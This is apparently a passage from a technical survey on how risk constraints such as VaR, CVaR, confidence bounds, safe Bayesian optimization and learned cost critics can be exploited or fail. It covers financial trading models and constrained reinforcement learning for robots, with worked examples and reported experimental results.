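They prove that neither a VaR limit nor an expected-shortfall limit on the final result reduces the highest expected utility this trader can approach. The proof assumes that the price of money in the worst states has no upper bound, as in the standard Black–Scholes model of stock prices.

Their proof constructs a bet that wins an amount *k* with probability 1 − α and suffers a huge loss with probability α. Suppose the rule limits expected shortfall over the worst share *p* of outcomes to *L*, and α is smaller than *p*. The bet meets the limit exactly if the loss is

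$$\frac{pL+(p-\alpha)k}{\alpha}.$$

As α shrinks, the loss grows roughly like 1/α. The trader's expected displeasure is at most about α times the loss raised to the power η, so it shrinks towards zero. The trader pays for the winnings by selling protection against the worst states, which brings in ever more money because prices there rise without limit. The trader can therefore make *k* as large as they like.

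For example, let *p* be 5%, *L* be 10 and *k* be 10, and suppose the trader's displeasure is the square root of the loss.

| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Expected shortfall | Expected displeasure | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 0.095 | 81 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 10 | 0.031 | 980 |
| 0.01% | 9,990 | 10 | 0.010 | 9,980 |

The trader prefers the bottom row, though expected shortfall is the same in all three rows. The last column suggests the remedy that Armstrong and Brigo propose, which is to limit the expected value of a quantity that grows faster than the loss. They show that even a modest penalty of this kind can restrain a trader with limited liability.

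The bet works only if losses can grow without bound. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization* (Chen, Stadje and Zhang, 2020) studies a company whose wealth can't fall below zero and which cares only about what remains after it repays its debts. For this company, a VaR limit and an expected-loss limit like Basak and Shapiro's lead to the same investments. Both limits reduce the probability of default, but when the company does default, nothing is left for its creditors.

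### Checking the limit continuously

All of these limits apply once, to the final result. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, instead consider a risk manager who recalculates VaR or expected shortfall at every moment. The calculation covers possible losses over a short period ahead and assumes the trader's position stays fixed.

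This check restrains even a trader who is indifferent to extreme losses, provided the asset's Sharpe ratio (its excess return divided by its volatility) isn't too high. With an interest rate of zero, the exact condition for a VaR limit is

$$\Big|\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\Big| < \frac{z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\Delta}},$$

where μ is the asset's expected return, σ its volatility and Δ the window in years. The number *z*_ε is how many standard deviations above its mean a normal variable lies with probability ε, which is 2.33 for 1%. In the paper's numerical examples the Sharpe ratio is 0.6 and the right-hand side is about 6.7, so the condition holds easily. The size of the permitted loss doesn't appear in it.

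When the condition holds, the check effectively caps the size of the trader's position. Reproducing the bet from Armstrong and Brigo's proof by trading stock may require an enormous position shortly before the deadline, which the cap prevents. The trader still gambles within the cap, generally taking the largest permitted position when losing money, so the level of the cap matters too. In one example, once the permitted loss exceeds about 130% of the starting capital, a risk-averse manager would be better off if the trader did nothing.

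Continuously checking expected shortfall fails again if the trader can buy derivatives, because a single contract can contain the rare, huge loss from the start. Whenever market movements bring the position to the limit, the trader replaces it with a new contract that passes the check.

The effect of a limit also depends on how it is checked. Basak and Shapiro report that when their limit is applied repeatedly over time, the investor's plan keeps the same structure and still leaves the worst states uninsured. But Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Cuoco, He and Isaenko in which a continuously updated VaR limit can reduce an ordinary investor's risk in every state.

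### From traders to trained policies

The trader's indifference applies most directly to reinforcement learning, because only the constraint discourages a policy in a CMDP from incurring cost. Once the delivery robot is past its threshold, it is closer to Armstrong and Brigo's trader than to Basak and Shapiro's investor.

The assumptions of a complete market and unlimited losses apply less well to the robot. It can't accept more risk in one corridor in exchange for less in another, although it can shift some risk by choosing its routes and speeds. Its losses are also bounded, since the total cost of an episode in Safety Gym is at most 1,000. The company in the model by Chen and colleagues is therefore a better guide. The rule makes bad runs rarer, but the policy may make them as bad as possible if that raises its reward. Training is also less thorough than mathematical optimization. A policy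 is unlikely to learn to exploit an event that occurs once in 10,000 runs if it rarely encounters one, but for the same reason its engineers can't rely on training to reveal the danger.

A continuous check on the robot would be something like a speed limit near people, which applies at every step instead of to the total for the trip. It can have a weakness similar to the one the trader exploits with derivatives. Suppose the check allows any manoeuvre with less than a 5% chance of a collision, and taking a blind corner at full speed has a 1% chance. The robot passes the check at every corner, but if the risks are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one collision in 100 corners.

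Some evidence from trained networks comes from deep hedging, in which a network learns to trade so that its gains offset losses on options a firm has sold. *Is the difference between deep hedging and delta hedging a statistical arbitrage?* (2024) found that, in simulated markets, such networks added speculative bets that profit from risks the measure misses when the risk measure penalized losses too little relative to gains. They did not add these bets when the measure was CVaR over a small enough share of the worst outcomes. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) also found no such bets with CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes. These results are encouraging for CVaR, but the networks were trained to reduce the risk measure itself. A policy that maximizes a separate reward under a CVaR limit can gain more from risks the limit leaves out.

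### Limiting the variance as well

Threshold rules are also hard to train with, because a strict rule leaves few bad runs to learn from. If ε is 2%, only about 20 runs in a batch of 1,000 contribute to an estimate of the tail average in CVaR. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this by limiting the mean and variance of the cost, which they can estimate from every run. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality. Let μ now be the mean cost and σ its standard deviation. For any λ > 0 and *t* ≥ 0,

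$$\Pr(C-\mu\ge\lambda)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\mu+t)^2\big]}{(\lambda+t)^2}\;=\;\frac{\sigma^2+t^2}{(\lambda+t)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = σ²/λ, where it equals σ²/(σ² + λ²). If the mean is below the limit, setting λ = ℓ − μ and requiring the result to be at most ε gives

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(\ell-\mu)^2.$$

With ε at 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, since √(1/0.02 − 1) = 7. Any policy that meets this condition also meets the corresponding CVaR limit, and therefore the threshold rule.

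Because variance depends on squared costs, the condition also restricts severity, much as Armstrong and Brigo's remedy does. For the rule "above 10 at most 5% of the time", it caps the variance at about 5.3. Policy B fails with a variance of 475. The policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 once in 2,000 runs also fails, with a variance of about 500, although it passes a CVaR limit of 10.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary in three simulated environments. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. PointGoal is a version of Safety Gym's goal-reaching task, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles to avoid. The limits on total cost were 150, 100 and 5.5 respectively, with ε at 2%. They trained each method with 30 random seeds per environment. The table compares Canary with CVaR-CPO, which limits CVaR; CPO, which here limits the violation rate directly; and PPO, which has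 no constraint. Each cell gives the violation rate, the share of seeds that kept it within 2%, and the reward, all measured over the second half of training.

| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%; 100%; 81 | 1.1%; 87%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 87%; 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%; 0%; 123 | 1.5%; 87%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 53%; 0.93 |
| CPO | 3.0%; 0%; 203 | 6.0%; 0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 7%; 0.96 |
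| PPO | 69.4%; 0%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 0%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 0%; 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate in every environment but earned less reward than the other three methods. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was equally reliable and earned 60% more. Tangri and Calliess also prove a bound on violations during training, but it grows without limit as the discount factor approaches one, and their experiments don't discount costs.

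Canary's margin below 2% could come from two sources. One is optimizer slack, where the policy stops short of what the Cantelli condition allows. The other is inequality slack, which exists because Cantelli's inequality has to hold for every possible distribution of costs and so overestimates the risk for most of them. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed ended up violating the Cantelli condition, so the whole margin was inequality slack. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds stayed within the condition and had both kinds.

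A stronger optimizer could remove the optimizer slack. It could also use up the inequality slack by finding a policy whose costs match Cantelli's worst case, in which a share ε of runs cost exactly ℓ and the rest all cost the same lower amount. But those bad runs would only just reach the limit, because higher costs would raise the variance and violate the condition.

The Canary experiments also show the danger of assuming that costs follow a normal distribution. The typical mean cost was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. If costs were normally distributed, the violation rates would be around one in a billion and one in ten million, respectively. The actual rates were about two million times higher in EcoAnt and thirty thousand times higher in PointGoal.

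Tangri and Calliess report how often costs exceeded the limit but not by how much, so their results don't show whether a threshold rule raises the cost of a trained policy's worst runs. To find out, researchers would need to train policies under a threshold rule and under other limits, then compare the costs of the runs that exceed the threshold. Such comparisons are hard to find. Moghimi and Ávila Pires come close by measuring the cost of episodes whose cost went over 25, but neither of their rules limited the probability of a bad episode.

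## Confidence bounds: how search selects the cases they miss

Engineers can put a confidence bound on a policy's estimated cost, just as the delivery robot's engineers put one on its distance from a person. They may make the allowance large enough to cover the error for any one policy with 95% probability. But training compares many policies, and those with badly underestimated costs are most likely to look safe when they aren't.

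### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased (their errors average out to zero).

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option *i* and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. Let *a* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is truly best. Then

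$$\tilde v_a - v_a \;\ge\; \tilde v_a - v_b \;\ge\; \tilde v_b - v_b.$$

The first step holds because *b* is truly at least as good as *a*, and the second because *a* has the higher estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because *b* is the same option whatever the estimates are. So the left-hand side, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, averages zero or more.

If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the average overestimate is 1.54 standard deviations. It shrinks when the options really differ, because the choice then depends more on their true values and less on the errors. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54. The 2006 paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which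 Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

### The same curse for constraints

The options that pass a cost limit are disproportionately those whose estimated costs are too low. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, describe this as a form of the optimizer's curse. A policy whose true cost is above the limit can pass only if its estimate is too low by more than the margin.

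Suppose every policy the robot's engineers consider has a true cost of 11, the limit is 10, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single policy passes if its estimate is at least one standard deviation too low, which has a probability of 0.16. Among 20 policies, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.16)^{20}\approx 0.97.$$

The engineers could add a margin of two standard deviations and accept only estimates of 8 or less. An estimate must then be three standard deviations too low to pass, and the probability that at least one of the 20 passes falls to 0.027. But if a computer searches 1,000 policies with the same margin, the probability rises to 0.74.

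A search usually includes safe policies too, but the optimizer may still choose an unsafe one. Suppose ten safe policies have a cost of 9 and a reward of 10, while ten unsafe policies have a cost of 11 and a reward of 12. Without a margin, each unsafe policy has only a 16% chance of passing, but there is an 82% chance that at least one passes, and the optimizer then prefers it for its higher reward. A margin of two standard deviations reduces the chance that any unsafe policy passes to 1.3%. It also rejects most of the safe policies, and about 18% of the time it leaves the robot with no permitted policy.

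A margin of "two standard deviations" means little unless the engineers also say how many policies they compared. The same problem arises if they keep retraining and retesting a failed policy until it passes.

### When the errors are shared

These figures assume that the errors in the estimates are independent. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share a component, such as a single guess about the amount of oil in a field, and that positive correlation reduces the expected disappointment. Similar policies tested in the same simulator also share errors. If the errors of any two policies have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes without a margin falls from 0.97 to 0.65. For 1,000 policies and a margin of two standard deviations, it falls from 0.74 to about 0.17. If all the errors are identical, a larger search adds no risk, and the two probabilities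 fall to 0.16 and 0.0013.

However, a shared error can let every unsafe policy through at once. If the robot's detector misses a quarter of all close steps, comparing policies won't reveal the fault, because they all look safer than they are.

### Bounds that hold for every option at once

Let *c*(*x*) be the true cost of option *x*, and *u*(*x*) an upper bound calculated from data. A pointwise bound promises that, for each *x*,

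$$\Pr\big(c(x)\le u(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

A uniform bound promises

$$\Pr\big(c(x)\le u(x)\ \text{for all } x\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The pointwise guarantee covers an option the engineers picked before they saw the data, but not one they picked because of the data. The uniform guarantee covers both, because when the bound holds for every option, a search can't select one where it fails.

The simplest way to get a uniform bound for *N* options is to allow each one a failure probability of δ/*N*. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most δ, however the errors are correlated. The table applies this to the robot example. Its last column gives the margin, in standard deviations, that keeps the chance of accepting any policy above the limit to 5%, even one only just above it.

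| Policies compared | Chance that one passes, no margin | Chance that one passes, margin of 2 | Margin for a uniform 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.0013 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.027 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | Almost 1 | 0.74 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 5.3 |

A millionfold increase in search only about triples the margin. But the bottom rows depend on errors being normally distributed far out in the tails, where engineers have almost no data. The Canary experiments showed how badly that assumption can fail for costs.

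Kim and Jang avoid it with a bound that holds for any distribution. They estimate the probability that each option's cost exceeds its budget by counting overruns in *n* independent samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, all *N* estimates are correct to within

$$a=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In a trial with 349 participants and 17 options, *a* is about 0.10 at 95% confidence, so an option that appears to exceed its budget 20% of the time might actually exceed it 30% of the time. Most of this allowance comes from the small sample, because *a* would still be 0.07 with one option and only 0.14 with 17,000.

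With enough fresh data, the correction for the number of candidates becomes very small. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) generates 1,000 candidate solutions and compares them on a separate set of a million random scenarios. The paper still makes this correction, because the candidate that looks best is the one most likely to have had a lucky draw. By Hoeffding's inequality, an allowance of about 0.2 percentage points would be enough for 95% confidence.

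These formulas apply only to a finite list of options, and training a neural network produces no such list because it adjusts the parameters continuously. Kim and Jang note that extending their guarantee to such policies would require replacing ln *N* with a measure of how flexible the whole class of policies is.

Engineers can also hold back data from training and use it to test only the final policy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out that such corrections fix the evaluation but don't help find a better policy if the chosen one turns out to be poor.

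Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically. Suppose the engineers know that true costs are normally distributed around 11 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the estimation errors also have a standard deviation of 1. They should read an estimate of 9 as a cost of 10, halfway between the estimate and the average. This adjustment stays correct on average however many policies they compare. Its weakness, as Ben-Haim notes, is that someone has to supply the probability distributions.

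### Choosing plans from estimated costs

Kim and Jang tested how much the curse matters when a planner chooses from a list of medical treatment plans or maintenance schedules. The planner estimates each plan's benefit and total cost from past records, then picks the plan with the highest estimated benefit among those that pass a cost test. They compared three main tests:

- The naive rule requires the estimated mean cost to be within the budget.
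- The margin rule adds a multiple of the cost's estimated standard deviation to the estimated mean, then applies the budget.
- The chance rule requires the estimated probability of exceeding the budget to be at most ε.

They ran the tests in four environments where they could calculate every plan's true cost and benefit. The table shows results for the naive and chance rules, with random errors of 15% in the estimates and ε at 20%. An overrun means the chosen plan's true mean cost is above the budget. The benefit lost is in percentage points of the success rate, compared with the best plan whose true mean cost is within the budget.

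| Environment | Naive: overruns | Naive: benefit lost | Chance: overruns | Chance: benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis simulator | 8.0% | 2.5 | 0.00% | 16.9 |
| Tumour simulator | 15.2% | 0.5 | 0.02% | 11.1 |
| Intensive-care records, simulated outcomes | 7.3% | 3.5 | 0.00% | 14.9 |
| Engine maintenance | 5.3% | 0.4 | 0.21% | 9.5 |

The chance rule does well here mainly because it is much stricter. A plan that stays within its budget at least 80% of the time usually has a mean cost well below that budget, which leaves room for estimation errors. A fairer test is the chosen plan's true probability of overrunning. This stayed within ε on average, but exceeded it in up to 47.9% of individual choices. At most 0.40% exceeded ε plus *a*, the allowance for search, and the theoretical limit is 5%. The limit was therefore dependable for individual choices only when it included this allowance.

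In the sepsis simulator, the naive rule overran the budget in 4.6% of cases when it chose from seven plans and in 8.0% when it chose from 21. The curse predicts an increase, but the 8.0% rate varied by 3.5 points between random seeds, and the larger list also contained more plans close to the budget.

Better estimates of benefit made the naive rule less safe. With no added error, it exceeded the limit in 12.8% of cases. Adding errors to the benefit estimates alone reduced this rate to 6.3%, because the rule then often missed the plan with the highest benefit, which tends to be near the limit. Adding errors to the cost estimates alone raised the rate from 12.8% to 14.0%. Engineers who improve a reward model but not the matching cost model may therefore increase violations.

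The chance rule failed clearly in one case, when a simple regression model predicted costs in the intensive-care environment. The model underestimated costs by only 5.3% on average, but its errors for individual plans ranged from −28% to +79%. The rule chose a plan that overran in at least 11.7% of cases. When Kim and Jang instead lowered every plan's apparent cost by 30% in this environment and added random errors, overruns reached only 6.6%. A large error common to all plans was less harmful than a small average error with large differences between plans, because the search could select the plans whose costs were most underestimated. Neural cost critics can have the same weakness.

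### Safe Bayesian optimization

Some methods apply the bound before every trial, not just to the final choice. Engineers use Bayesian optimization to tune a few settings of a machine when each trial is expensive. Safe Bayesian optimization also requires every setting tried to be safe. This matters if the delivery robot's engineers are tuning its brakes in an occupied building, where testing a dangerous setting could injure someone.

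The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It assumes that each setting *x* has an unknown score *f*(*x*), that the setting is safe if the score is at least *h*, and that the engineers know at least one safe setting to start from. After each trial it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that similar settings have similar scores. The model gives every setting a predicted score μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which is larger far from the settings already tried. SafeOpt then calculates the interval

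$$\mu(x)\pm\beta\,\sigma(x).$$

High scores are safe here, so the low end of the interval is the pessimistic one. SafeOpt classifies a setting as safe if its lower bound is at least *h*, or if it is close enough to such a setting that the score can't fall below *h* on the way. The second condition uses a Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the score can change. From the settings it classifies as safe, SafeOpt selects those that might be the best or might reveal new safe settings, then tries the one with the widest interval.

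The safety of the method depends on the scaling factor β. For the interval to hold for all settings and all trials at once with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to set

$$\beta_t = B+\frac{R}{s}\sqrt{2\ln\Big(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\big(I+K_t/s^2\big)\Big)}.$$

*R* describes the size of the measurement noise, *s*² is the noise variance used in the model, and *I* is the identity matrix. The matrix *K_t* contains the similarities between the tried settings, computed with the model's similarity function, or kernel. *B* is an upper limit on the norm of *f*, which is larger for functions that have larger values or change more abruptly than the kernel leads one to expect. Because the confidence bound is uniform, SafeOpt can use any rule to choose its next setting from the data so far.

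In practice, programmers replace β with a constant. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published work and knew of no implementation that used a valid bound. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest that this is partly because the older formulas were awkward to use. The first contained large constants, and a later improvement was hard to calculate. Wide intervals can also stop SafeOpt from exploring at all. A normal variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time, which makes a factor of 2 look reasonable, but that probability applies to only one setting at a time.

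### What happens when β is 2

Fiedler and colleagues first checked the intervals without any search. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 random inputs, added noise to the function's values, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the function stayed inside the interval everywhere from −2 to 2. With β at 2, the function left the interval in 27% of cases on average. Some of these failures may lie in regions without data, because the inputs all came from between 0 and 1.

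They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, starting from a random safe setting each time. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so part of the range was unsafe. With β at 2, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs (28.62%). This was the highest rate among the 100 functions, and the average was 3.95%.

The 2,862 failures came mainly from a bound that was never valid, rather than from the optimizer's curse. The formula requires β to be greater than 10 for a function whose norm is 10, and the intervals failed often even on random data that no search had selected. Search probably adds to the problem, since SafeOpt is designed to explore the edge of the region it classifies as safe, and one mistaken lower bound can lead it to classify neighbouring settings as safe too. But the experiment doesn't measure this effect. The 27% and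 3.95% aren't comparable, because the first counts any failure of the interval anywhere and the second counts only unsafe settings that SafeOpt tried. Researchers could isolate the effect of search by comparing the settings SafeOpt picks with random ones from the same supposedly safe region.

### Two repairs and what they assume

The first repair is to use the valid formula, and Fiedler and colleagues call the result Real-β-SafeOpt. It needs the right kernel, a limit on the noise and, above all, a correct value for *B*. The second, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), stops using the Gaussian process for safety. If a trial at setting *x* gives a measured score *y*, LoSBO accepts another setting *x′* as safe when

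$$y-E-L\cdot\mathrm{dist}(x,x')\ge h,$$

where *E* is the largest possible measurement error and *L* is the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the robot's brakes score 0.9 at one setting, the threshold is 0.5, the measurement could be wrong by 0.1, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting. The engineers can then safely move the setting by up to (0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.15 units.

The table compares the methods on the 100 functions, with δ set to 1% for Real-β-SafeOpt. Final performance is how far the best setting found exceeds the threshold, as a share of the maximum possible.

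| Method | Runs with a violation | Worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, *B* = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, *B* = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, *B* = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

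The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, but with *B* at 2.5, the violation rate on the worst function was more than 13 times the 1% target, even though the average rate appears to meet it. Raising *B* restores safety, but many runs then never get started. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive *B* from ordinary engineering knowledge in realistic cases, so a user can't tell which row of the table applies to their case. The researchers also saw violations return when the model assumed that scores vary much more smoothly than they do. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) still lists the norm and the choice of kernel as weak points of SafeOpt's bounds.

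LoSBO also used β = 2 in these experiments, with no violations. In LoSBO, β affects only which safe setting to try next, so a bad value can waste trials but can't make them unsafe. If *L* and *E* are correct, the trials are certain to be safe, not just likely to be. Engineers may be able to work out both from the physics of a machine or a detailed simulation. They can't safely measure *L* on the machine first, because they would have to try settings before knowing whether they are safe. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated *L* from the true function, which no real user would have, and added 10%. They also have no proof that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it doesn't in some unusual cases.

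Other researchers have changed the guarantee or its assumptions. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, assume nothing about the shape of the constraint function but accept a chosen rate of violations above zero. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends bounds that hold for all settings and all trials to more kinds of noise. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety for each iteration, but small risks can still add up over a long run, as they do for the robot at its blind corners.

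SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. Fiedler and colleagues offer a variant of LoSBO that handles somewhat more dimensions, but a neural-network policy can have millions of parameters. For such policies, engineers usually rely on a learned estimate of the cost, without a bound that covers every policy training might reach.

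## Learned cost estimates and world models: when policies profit from their errors

A cost critic is usually a neural network trained alongside the policy that learns from its predictions. Suppose the delivery robot's critic predicts a cost of 9 for the corridor with glass partitions, but the true cost is 30. A robot trained to save time within a cost budget of 25 will learn to use that corridor and keep using it until the prediction rises.

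### How cost critics come to understate danger

A critic learns partly from its own predictions. When the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, it incurs an immediate cost *c* and arrives in a new state *s′*. Training then moves the prediction $Q_c(s,a)$ towards the target

$$c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a'),$$

where *a′* is the robot's next action. The trouble begins when the algorithm picks *a′* because its predicted cost is low. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, point out that constrained algorithms do this whenever the policy is over its budget, since they then adjust it to reduce the predicted cost. Even if the error *e* in each prediction averages zero,

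$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a'}\big(Q_c(s',a')+e_{a'}\big)\Big]\;\le\;\min_{a'}Q_c(s',a').$$

This is the optimizer's curse occurring inside the training loop. Suppose the robot has four possible actions, each with a true future cost of 20, and each prediction is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low, independently of the others. The lowest prediction is 16 unless all four are too high, which happens one time in sixteen, so it averages 16.5. The critic then uses this figure to train its prediction for the previous state. If the robot also chooses among four actions there, with new independent errors, the lowest prediction is about 7 too low on average.

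Gao and colleagues checked for this bias in two standard algorithms, CPO and a Lagrangian method. They compared the critics' predictions with the true costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. In the environments they plotted, the predictions were consistently too low during training.

New data should help, because when the robot drives down the glass corridor, it records the close steps and the predicted cost goes up. A policy is more likely to correct an underestimate than an overestimate, since it rarely tries actions with a high predicted cost. But each correction requires a real violation, and by then the policy may have moved on to another action whose cost is underestimated. Networks can also forget dangers that are missing from recent training data, and the policy then returns to them.

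Younger (2026) notes in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* that an optimizer steers toward inputs where a learned model wrongly predicts high returns or complete safety. Offline training, which uses only logged data, offers no way to detect these errors, so they go uncorrected.

### Raising the cost near remembered dangers

Gao and colleagues' remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores the unsafe states that the policy visited in the previous round of training. It then adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them:

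$$c^I(s)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\lVert f(s)-f(s_i)\rVert^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001.$$

Here *f* compresses a state into fewer numbers, and the sum covers the ten stored states nearest to *s*. Before rescaling, the extra cost is 3.2 if all ten match *s* exactly and 0.95 if they all lie at a distance of 0.1.

The critic trains on the ordinary cost plus β times this extra cost. The weight β rises when the critic underestimates the costs measured on recent runs and falls when it overestimates them. MICE therefore puts its margin near known dangers and sizes it by the critic's measured error.

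In four of the eight simulated tasks, a robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four it runs under a speed limit. The cost limit was 25, and each method trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds. MICE violated the limit less than the earlier methods, usually with similar or higher reward, and its cost predictions were much closer to the true costs. Gao and colleagues show all of these results as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

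Adding any cost tightens the constraint, so fewer violations alone don't prove that underestimation was the cause. When Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the reward fell, and the policy violated the limit more often with 5 than with 3. Where the extra cost is applied seems to matter more than its size. They also trained two critics and used the higher prediction, a common way to reduce this kind of bias. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, because the critics' errors were correlated.

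The theory behind MICE is weaker than the experiments. After one update, the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d-I+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

*I* is the expected total of the weighted extra cost, which acts like a margin below the budget *d*. The parameter φ limits how far the policy may change in one update, and ε is the largest average difference in any state between the predicted costs of the new and old policies' actions. With the experiments' settings of γ = 0.99 and φ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400 times ε, which exceeds the budget of 25 unless ε is below about 0.018.

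A second theorem shows that the critic converges to the correct values, but it assumes a finite table of states that the policy visits infinitely often. It also relies on a factor of γⁿ in the formula for β at the *n*th update. At γ = 0.99 this factor is below 0.01 by the 500th update, so the extra cost fades whether or not the critic has become accurate.

### The safety paradox

*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety paradox. A critic can learn where danger begins only from examples of violations. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations, so the critic's estimates get worse and the policy that relies on them becomes less safe again.

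They analyse a critic that predicts

$$F(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

where *N* is the number of steps until the first violation. *F* is 1 if the system is already violating the constraint and close to 0 if a violation is far off. Suppose engineers estimate *F* by averaging over *K* independent runs from the same state. If *N* has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected error, as a share of the true value, is at most

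$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so μ rises and the denominator γ^μ shrinks. Yang and colleagues also prove, under several assumptions, that σ is at least as large for the safer policy. One assumption is that each policy has at least a 50% chance of moving closer to a violation at every step, so the theorem covers only states from which either policy would eventually reach one.

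The theorems concern the bound on the error, which can grow much faster than the error itself. With γ = 0.99 and 100 runs, the bound is 2.7% if violations come after 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If they come after 500 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 100, the bound is about 15,000%, which is useless. But if *N*, the number of steps before a violation, is normally distributed, the standard error of the estimate rises only from about 1% to 13% of the true value.

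To solve this, Yang and colleagues add a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the main policy. It switches on when more than 95% of recent states look safe, and then collects half of the data. The algorithm reweights these samples because the main policy would have visited them less often. The versions with and without the second policy use the same total amount of data.

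The researchers tested the method on 14 Safety-Gymnasium environments with five random seeds. Without the second policy, unsafe samples made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all environments, and sudden bursts of violations continued to the end of training. With the second policy, most environments had about ten times as many unsafe samples, and the main policy's violations stayed close to zero. The researchers also measured the critic's errors in four environments, on 100,000 states each, and found that the errors were much more tightly grouped around zero when the second policy was used.

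This is good evidence that unsafe samples improve the critic and the policy, but less direct evidence for the full cycle, because the researchers measured the critic's errors after training had converged rather than as the policy became safer. The remedy should also be run in a simulator, because the second policy is meant to violate the constraint.

The paradox matters most for designs that allow no violations, such as the zero-cost constraints that Wagner and colleagues recommend for collisions. A policy that uses up a budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 keeps giving its critic unsafe examples to learn from. MICE could have a similar problem, because its memory holds only recent unsafe states and would run short of them if the policy stopped visiting any.

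### Pessimistic critics and their price

The usual margin for a learned critic is pessimism. Engineers train several critics, called an ensemble, from different starting points or on different samples of the data. They then treat disagreement between the critics as a sign of uncertainty and use

$$Q_{\text{pess}}(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)+k\,\sigma_Q(s,a),$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average prediction, $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of the predictions, and *k* sets the degree of caution. If five critics predict costs of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 for a route and *k* is 2, the pessimistic estimate is 23.2.

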